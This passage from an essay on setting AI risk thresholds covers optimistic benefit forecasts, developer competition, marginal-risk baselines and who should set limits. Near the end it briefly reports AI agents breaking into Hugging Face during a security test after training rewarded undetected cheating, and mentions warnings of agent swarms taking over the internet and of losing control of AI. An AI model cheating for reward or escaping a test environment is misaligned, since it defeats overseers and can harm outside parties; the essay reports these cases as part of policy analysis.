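On average, forecasters overestimated benefits and underestimated costs for every type of project, and they didn't improve over the period. But the average project delivered 94% of its forecast benefits. If AI forecasts were equally optimistic, a true benefit of 10 would be forecast as 10.6, and the limit would rise from 0.99% to 1.05%. Even the average error for rail would raise it only to 1.5%. This record is good evidence that forecasters lean towards optimism, but not that they typically exaggerate benefits fivefold.

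Forecasts of AI's benefits are probably less accurate than forecasts of road traffic. Rail forecasts were much less accurate than road forecasts, and rail planners have to guess how many drivers will change their habits, while road planners can count the cars already using nearby routes. Someone predicting cures that a model might help find has even less data to work from.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%. Their description of such analysis as "worse than worthless" seems too harsh. Most of the error comes from underestimated costs, and for roads their own averages imply an overstatement of only about 30%. A project can also fall short of its forecast and still be worth building. If planners expected a railway to return $4 for every dollar spent, the average errors for rail would cut the return to about $1.90. Some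 projects exceed expectations. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher than forecast.

Large projects that disappoint at first have seldom caught up with their forecasts, although optimists sometimes reply that a disappointing technology only needs more time. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and it had still not caught up after twenty years. Software is easier to improve than a tunnel, however, so AI may be more likely to recover from a slow start.

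### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists disagree far more about AI's effect on the economy than rail planners did about passenger numbers. The best-known forecasts date from before 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI would take over or assist with, about 4.6%, by the expected cost saving on those tasks, about 14%. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI could raise world output by 7% over a decade. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, judged it plausible that advanced AI would bring "explosive" growth this century, meaning more than 30% a year.

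After ten years of 30% growth, the economy would be about eleven times as large as after ten years of 2% growth. If Acemoglu's forecast were a benefit of 1 on the scale used above, the Goldman Sachs forecast would be about 11, and a decade of explosive growth would be more than 1,500. With a loss of 1,000, the break-even risks would be about 0.1%, 1% and 60%. These figures exaggerate the spread because extra income is worth less to people who are already rich, which Jones's models take into account. But a regulator could still justify approving or refusing almost any system by choosing which forecast to use.

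Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI itself. Acemoglu considered the tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI within a decade, while Davidson considered AI able to do almost all human work. A regulator deciding about a particular model therefore has to ask which description fits it, because a developer can't claim the benefits of Davidson's AI for a model that mostly drafts emails.

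### What companies and programmers gained in 2026

Newer evidence comes from people who use the models at work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that McKinsey carried out in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year before, although more organisations had moved beyond trials. About 6% attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called its effect significant.

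The survey also allows a rough check on earlier expectations. The share of respondents who predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about double the share who now report that it did. These managers and employees had expected AI to change their organisations faster than it has.

Profit can understate AI's benefit, because competition may force companies that save money to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. People can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a trial by METR, described by Quartz, programmers believed that AI had helped them finish 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR later found signs that newer tools do save time, though it considered that evidence unreliable.

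In the most informative study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how much the two produced at each stage, from saving small changes to releasing finished software.

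| Measure of output | Increase with all types of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

A forecaster who assumed that useful software would grow as fast as coding activity would have overstated the increase sixfold. Even the 30% may overstate the growth in useful software. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not, and a growing share of them had hardly any users. Either many of the extra apps are poor or customers need more time to find them.

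Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. The researchers estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that means, suppose code and review are equally important at the start, and call the amount of code x, where 1 is the old level. If the amount of review stays the same, output is

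(0.5x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3).

When x rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. This calculation simplifies the researchers' model, which has several stages, but it shows how an enormous improvement in one task can improve the result only modestly.

The study misses some benefits because it covers only public projects, not the software that companies write for themselves. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their figures may not apply to other fields. But AI has advanced furthest in software, so anyone who expects faster results in medicine should explain why.

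### Who discovered the enzyme system

On the day Amodei addressed the Security Council, Anthropic announced its first discovery in molecular biology. According to Hindustan Times, about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

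Anthropic named the system ART but doesn't know what it does. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system around it.

Within days, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that he said his team had studied the system for four years without publishing. He asked whether Claude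 had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to such records.

Even if Anthropic is right about this, the benefit would be smaller than the announcement suggests. If Mestre's team would have published in a year, Claude brought the discovery forward by a year at most, whether or not it drew on the team's work. Amodei also said that a group at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. A regulator who credited Claude with the whole value of a possible gene-editing tool would be counting the total benefit instead of the benefit Claude added. But Claude finished in 21 hours a search that might have taken an expert weeks or months, and saving that time would be valuable even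 if it led to nothing new.

The comparison with CRISPR also needs care. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduces the finding by describing three odd features of nature that transformed biology, including a heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring that laboratories now use to copy DNA. These are among the most successful discoveries of the past century, so a regulator forecasting the value of ART should look at what became of all the enzyme systems that once seemed intriguing, most of which never led to a medicine.

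### Reasons to think forecasts are too low

Optimists can answer that experts have often underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most experts did not expect AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test before 2030, but o3 did so years earlier. Forecasters who underestimate what models can do may also underestimate their benefits.

But people who underestimate a model's abilities can still overestimate its effects. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with access to AI did far worse than forecasters had expected. Similarly, programmers using AI have produced enormously more code but only slightly more finished software. A surprisingly high test score is therefore a weak reason to raise a forecast of benefits in proportion.

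The optimists' best reply is that bottlenecks can disappear. If AI learned to review code as well as it writes code, both inputs in the formula above could rise by 180%, and output with them. Measurements from 2026 would then be a poor guide to 2028. Nobody can rule this out, and a regulator who relied only on past results would notice the change late.

Some benefits also take decades to produce revenue. Scientists first reported the repeats now called CRISPR in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on them in 2023. In the meantime, a method that counted only revenue would have valued the original observation at almost nothing.

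AI companies have begun to produce scientific results that outsiders can test. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. At the middle of those ranges, a laboratory that needed ten working proteins could test about 35 designs instead of 80. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, though the main figures come from Anthropic. Such a protein is only an early step towards a drug, but this is better evidence of benefit than the enzyme system, because the designs had to work in a laboratory and their success rate can be compared with a typical one.

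People can also exaggerate the loss from a catastrophe, which distorts the calculation in the opposite direction. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Homeland Security News Wire treats this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, but accepts that it deserves investigation. Suppose a system has a benefit of 10 and a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, so that it is worth about 5. If a campaigner persuades the regulator that the loss would be 5,000, the system will appear to be worth about −15, and the regulator will refuse it.

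A regulator who discounted every forecast of benefits and believed every forecast of disaster would make many mistakes of this kind. But errors in forecasting benefits are easier to correct, because benefits arrive often enough for someone to compare forecasts with results, while forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe have no such record. Companies also have reason to understate the risk, especially when they compete.

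### Correcting the forecasts

Regulators can reduce this inflation of the tolerated risk in several ways, but each has a drawback if the optimists are right. The table again uses the example of the developer who forecasts a benefit of 50. The last two columns show the worst mistake the regulator could make about a single system if the true benefit is 10 and if it is 50.

| Treatment of the forecast | Benefit counted | Tolerated risk | Largest net loss if the true benefit is 10 | Largest net gain given up if it is 50 |
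|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 50 | 4.8% | 38 | 0 |
| Correct it by the record of rail projects | 33 | 3.2% | 22 | 16 |
| Shrink it halfway to 10 | 30 | 2.9% | 19 | 19 |
| Count only a demonstrated benefit of 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 0 | 40 |

The most obvious remedy is to have an independent body make the forecast instead of the AI company. It would have less reason to exaggerate and could ask questions the company would rather avoid, such as what a rival's model already does. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend independent audits for public projects, and want forecasters to be rewarded or penalized for their accuracy. Sydney's Lane Cove tunnel drew less than half the forecast traffic, after which its operator went bankrupt and the forecast led to a lawsuit. AI regulators could impose a milder penalty by refusing forecasts from a company whose earlier ones were badly wrong.

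But independent forecasters know less about the models and may have to get most of their information from the company. Caputo and colleagues warn that companies may also capture auditors and regulators. If the optimists are right, the main drawback is delay. A six-month review of a system that would bring benefits of 10 a year for five years gives up 5 of the 50. Independence also doesn't reduce the optimizer's curse, which affects honest forecasters too.

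A regulator can also correct a forecast using the record of similar ones. In reference class forecasting, planners look up how far past projects of the same type fell short and adjust the new forecast by that amount. Britain and Denmark require this for some public investment. For AI, it is hard to choose which record to use. If AI forecasts are like those for rail, the forecast of 50 becomes 33. If they are like those for roads, it becomes 48, and the limit barely changes. If the forecaster has treated coding activity as finished software, the forecast becomes about 8.

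AI companies could start building a better record of their forecasts now. Anthropic already describes the benefits of its models in its regular Risk Reports. If it added dated, numerical forecasts, such as how many hours a model would save hospital staff by the following year, readers could check them in a later report. After a few years, a regulator would know how much to trust each company's forecasts. The method would still fail if AI suddenly became much more useful, because the correction would be based on earlier models, which faced bottlenecks that no longer existed.

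Counting only demonstrated benefits is the strictest approach, and is close to how the FDA treats drugs. It leaves little room for exaggeration and rewards companies that run good trials. But it also loses the most if the optimists are right. A system with a true benefit of 50 and a risk just over 1% would fail, giving up a net gain of about 40. The rule would be hardest on basic research, since a model that found the next CRISPR might have no demonstrated benefits for decades. A regulator could soften the rule by first allowing a limited release, provided that was safe enough, and counting the benefits researchers measured during it.

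As a compromise, the regulator can shrink the forecast by moving it part of the way towards a prior, the benefit expected from a typical system of the same kind. With a prior of 10, a forecast of 50 shrunk halfway becomes 30, which gives a risk limit of 2.9%. The system with a 4% risk would then fail, as it should if its true benefit is 10.

The correct amount of shrinking depends on how reliable forecasts are. If V is the variance of true benefits among similar systems and E is the variance of the forecasting errors, the forecast should get a weight of

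V / (V + E),

and the prior should get the rest. Halfway is right if the two variances are equal. This also removes the optimizer's curse, at least when both quantities follow a normal distribution. Suppose the true benefits of five systems vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and so do the forecasting errors. The highest forecast will average 16.6, while the system it describes will have an average benefit of 13.3. Shrinking 16.6 halfway to 10 gives exactly that.

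A company that knows the formula can defeat it by inflating its forecast. If the regulator moves every forecast halfway to 10, a company that expects 50 can forecast 90, and the regulator will count 50. Shrinking therefore works best on independent forecasts. The choice of prior also reopens the disagreement between Acemoglu and Davidson, because someone who expects explosive growth will think 10 is far too low.

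A simpler safeguard is the wide safety margin discussed earlier. Koessler and colleagues cite Google's 2018 promise to go ahead with materially risky AI only if it believed the benefits "substantially" outweighed the risks, which they call a very vague risk threshold. A regulator could make it precise by requiring the expected gain to be five times the expected loss. A forecast of 50 would then justify a risk of only about 1%, which is the correct limit if the developer had exaggerated fivefold. But the rule would be just as strict with a developer who hadn't exaggerated. The fixed ceiling in the combined rule would also limit the risk that an exaggerated forecast could justify, though it wouldn't correct the forecast.

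A regulator choosing among these remedies is judging how likely the optimists are to be right. If a benefit of 50 and a benefit of 10 are equally likely, the expected benefit is 30, and shrinking the optimistic forecast halfway toward the lower one gives the right limit of 2.9%. If the optimists have only a one in ten chance of being right, the expected benefit is 14, and the regulator should tolerate a risk of about 1.4%.

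## Which rule holds when many developers compete

A threshold that restrains one careful company may not restrain ten that are racing to release similar models. A company that waits while its rivals go ahead loses customers, so it has a reason to conclude that its own model passes. Even if every company tests honestly and every model passes, the small risks they take can add up to a large one.

### Shading the estimates

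Under a benefit-weighted threshold, a developer can skew two estimates instead of one, so each needs a smaller change. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and a model has a true benefit of 10 units and a true risk of 4%, about four times the break-even risk. The developer estimates the risk by multiplying five probabilities and the benefit by multiplying four factors. To get under a fixed ceiling of 1%, it must cut each probability by about 24%. To pass the benefit-weighted test, it can cut each probability by 14% and raise each benefit factor by 17%. Reviewers would find these smaller changes harder to spot. The combined rule is no easier to game than the fixed ceiling alone, since a model has to pass both tests.

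Koessler and colleagues propose a separate assessor for each step of an attack. This would make the risk estimate harder to manipulate, but each assessor needs to estimate the chance of success for people who have completed the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all would-be attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Even honest assessors who picture an average attacker at every step will each answer 45%, which gives about a 1.8% chance of completing all five. The true chance is about 16%, roughly nine times higher, because nearly everyone who gets past the early steps is skilled.

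Regulators can also test the assessors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which a cybersecurity expert was asked to review twelve probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with the reasons given for them. A reviewer who lets false figures through is probably deferring to whoever wrote the first draft, who would often be the developer.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows further checks from the Basel rules, which set how much capital banks must hold against losses. Banks that used their own risk models could lower their capital requirement by lowering their risk estimates, and regulators later tightened the rules. The AI version would include standard tables of how much each safeguard reduces estimated risk, a right for outside auditors to inspect the figures, and dual disclosure, which in banking means publishing the result of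 the standard method beside the bank's own. With a standard table, the flu researcher Ron Fouchier could not have divided his risk estimate by 100 for quarantine unless the table allowed it. But developers would favour the safeguards with the largest reductions in the table, and one wrong entry would distort every company's estimate.

### Ceilings that companies abandon

A strict ceiling protects people only while the company keeps to it. Suppose a company with no ceiling would take a 1% risk. If it adopts a ceiling of 0.01% but has an even chance of dropping it under pressure, the average risk is about 0.5%. If it adopts a ceiling of 0.1% and has only a one in ten chance of dropping it, the average is about 0.2%, so the looser ceiling gives more protection.

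Companies do drop commitments under pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger levels, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. Its seven reviewers, who included Stuart Russell, were not neutral about strict limits, but the companies' policies support the finding.

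*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, the policy required only that a rival had passed, or would soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed a sentence in September 2025 that it had published that February, which said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

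This is good evidence that companies give up burdensome promises when rivals don't match them. It is weaker evidence about numerical ceilings, because none of these companies had set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

A benefit-weighted threshold might well survive longer than a fixed one, since a company under pressure can raise its forecast of the benefits instead of changing the rule. This advantage is doubtful because outsiders noticed when the pledges to pause disappeared, but would find it much harder to notice a forecast rising from 10 to 50.

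Even a company that keeps its limit may achieve little alone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. A law binding every developer would remove most of the penalty for keeping such limits, at least within one country.

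### Small risks that add up

If n releases each carry an independent risk p, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A ceiling of 0.1% per release allows a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 releases. Ten developers with four releases a year each would reach 100 releases in two and a half years.

| Releases by all developers | Total risk if each release carries 0.1% | Limit per release that holds the total near 0.1% |
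|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |

The releases may not be independent. If every model relies on the same safety technique, they may all be safe or all be dangerous, and the total risk could be as low as 0.1%. But models can also make one another more dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that someone might do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone, and assessing each model separately would miss this.

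Companies could also game a limit per release by saving up four updates and releasing them as one. A yearly limit for each developer would prevent that, but the total risk would still rise with every new developer. To control the total, a regulator has to cap it and divide it among the developers. With a cap of 0.1% a year and ten developers, each could add about 0.01%, and when an eleventh arrived, the others would each have to give up an eleventh of their share. The regulator could instead auction the shares. Benefits would then influence who took the risk without increasing the total, but the highest bidder would be the company expecting the most revenue, which might not be the one doing the most good.

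Benefit weighting has the same problem. If each of 100 models brings a benefit of 1 and a catastrophe costs 1,000, the break-even risk for each model is about 0.1%, and the total risk again reaches 9.5%. A supporter could accept that risk if the benefits added up to 100, since a benefit of 100 has a break-even risk of about 9%.

But rival companies often build similar models. Suppose the 100 releases consist of ten groups of near-copies, and each group is worth only 1 in total. The total benefit is then 10, which would justify a total risk of about 1%. Every company could still claim a benefit of 1, because its model would deliver that much if the others didn't exist. Society would then face an expected loss of 95 for an expected gain of about 9.

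Counting only the benefit each model adds beyond what rivals' models already provide would avoid this. Developers have a reason to account for those models when estimating risk but ignore them when estimating benefits, so a regulator should require the same baseline for both. If an attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model, a vaccine researcher probably could have too.

### A baseline that moves

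Total risk can also rise when developers measure each model against those already on the market. Suppose the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 0.1% without AI, each generation of models raises it by a fifth, and a regulator lets a new model add at most 0.05 percentage points.

| Generation | Total yearly risk | Points added to the previous generation's risk | Points added to the risk without AI |
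|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.144% | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.173% | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.207% | 0.035 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.249% | 0.041 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.299% | 0.050 | 0.199 |

All six generations pass if the baseline is the previous generation, but the third fails if the baseline is a world without AI. By the sixth generation, the risk has tripled, and AI has added about four times as much risk as the limit seems to allow.

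*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. It recommends that developers state their baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. One way to stop the baseline from drifting is to fix it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this by comparing every scenario with a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate over time, because nobody can observe what attackers would now be doing without AI.

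Using a competitor's model as the baseline creates further difficulties. Williams and colleagues explain that a company would have to know what the rival's model can do, how good its safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own would increase the overall danger. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, so a company may underestimate them. If two companies make this mistake and relax their safeguards to match, each gives the other a reason to relax them further. One company that releases a model with poor safeguards could also lead many others to lower theirs at once.

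Whether a developer adds to the danger by copying a careless rival depends on the type of harm. A determined attacker needs only one badly protected model, so a second may make little difference. But the harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users.

European transport regulators raise standards by using existing systems as a baseline. Under a French principle called GAMAB, roughly "globally at least as good", a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. An AI regulator could apply the same principle by comparing each new model with the safest similar one.

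Despite these problems, regulators have good reasons to use marginal risk. If the background risk of an epidemic is 0.3% a year and the ceiling on total risk is 0.1%, nobody could release a harmless model, or even one that made epidemics less likely. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because researchers can compare people who have a model with people who don't. Finally, using marginal risk directs safety effort to where it helps. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says safety frameworks are especially valuable when a model offers more than existing tools do.

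The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. But the difference can be much larger if the risk comes only from the first developer to succeed. Suppose three companies each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of losing control of it. The total risk is about 89%. If one company dropped out, it would still be about 86%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3 percentage points.

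With this reply, the arithmetic of marginal risk holds, but it can still badly mislead a regulator. The three companies' contributions add up to 9 points, which leaves 80 points of risk for which no company would be held responsible. A company deciding alone may reasonably consider only the difference it makes, but a regulator who can stop all three has to consider the total.

### Probabilities that nobody trusts

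Some critics think the probabilities are too unreliable to use in any of these rules. An essay in Breakthrough Journal expresses scepticism about putting numbers on AI doom and recommends examining the particular ways a catastrophe could happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. The essay attributes the break-in to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. A company could correct all of these without estimating any probabilities.

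This is good advice about what to repair, but once a company has fixed the faults it knows about, someone still has to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough for release. MIRI, a research organisation that wants to halt the development of much more capable AI, makes this point against the leading developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It invites any company that considers its risk acceptably low to "show their work" by putting numbers on that belief, and it expects those numbers to be hard to defend.

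The implied probabilities can be very small, like the one in 8 million calculated earlier for a system worth $10 billion. A company's managers may not have so precise a belief, and their next decision may imply a very different probability. So the reply shows that a company can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a probability, but not that a stated probability would be accurate. A company could also use a precise but poorly supported figure to make a guess look scientific.

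Unreliable estimates are also more dangerous when several companies make them, even honestly. Suppose five developers build similar models with a true risk of 0.1%. Suppose also that their estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the truth and as widely spread as the expert answers on epidemic risk described earlier. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.001%, a hundredth of the true risk. If the ceiling is also 0.001%, then about half the time at least one developer would approve a model whose risk is a hundred times the limit.

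This is the optimizer's curse applied to risk, and neither a fixed ceiling nor a benefit-weighted threshold protects against it. Regulators could reduce the problem by having one panel assess all similar models and using the panel's middle estimate, so that one optimistic assessor could not decide the result.

### Who should set the threshold

Norwegian petroleum regulations require operators to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) uses expected utility theory to argue that criteria set by industry would not generally serve society as a whole. It concludes that if a country uses such criteria at all, the authorities should set them, as they do in Britain.

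Suppose a release would earn an AI company $10 billion, and the most the company can lose is its entire value of $100 billion. The break-even formula gives the company a risk limit of 10/110, or about 9%. Society would gain $20 billion from the release but could suffer an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million per life. The formula gives society a limit of 20/1,020, or about 2%. Even if the company calculates its own limit perfectly, that limit is more than four times society's.

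Aven and Vinnem (2004) had earlier argued that regulators of offshore oil and gas could do better without predefined limits, by looking broadly at the cost-effectiveness of safety measures, much as under ALARP. That approach also has trouble with competition, because a regulator who asks only whether each precaution is worth its cost may never ask whether there are too many developers.

The case for leaving the threshold to developers rests mainly on knowledge and speed. Developers understand their models best and can revise a limit within weeks when a test turns out to be misleading. Norway's rule reflects the principle that whoever runs a dangerous operation is fully responsible for finding and controlling its hazards. Koessler and colleagues, who think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, acknowledge that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check whether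 companies comply. Governments also have interests of their own, and in the dispute over military uses, the company wanted a stricter limit than the government did.

These are better reasons for letting developers design the tests and safeguards than for letting them decide how much danger other people should face. A company can understand how its model works without knowing what risk the public will accept.

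Few experts want companies to decide alone. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD network of AI policy experts, to take part in their 2025 survey. The 166 who did so, in September and October 2024, rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
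| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (1.56), preferably accredited third parties (1.28).

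Their views on the rules come closest to the British framework. They supported an upper limit on risk (1.25) and, below it, a duty to add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). But they were neutral about automatically banning a system that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), and much preferred further scrutiny before deployment (1.49). They supported cost-benefit analysis (0.59) and limits from other industries (0.61) almost equally as ways to set a risk threshold, so the survey offers little evidence for either side of the argument about benefits.

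Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. Many participants skipped questions, only about a fifth worked in the private sector, and asking how to set thresholds may have led participants to assume that thresholds are desirable. The answers also predate the changes developers made to their policies in 2025 and 2026.

A panel could set the threshold, but the way risk adds up across companies is a further reason for a public authority to enforce it. Ten companies can each stay within their own limits and together exceed any sensible total, and none of them has the authority to keep an eleventh out. A national regulator has that authority only within its own borders. According to the Future of Life Institute, the developers that say they would support a pause would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and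 China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.
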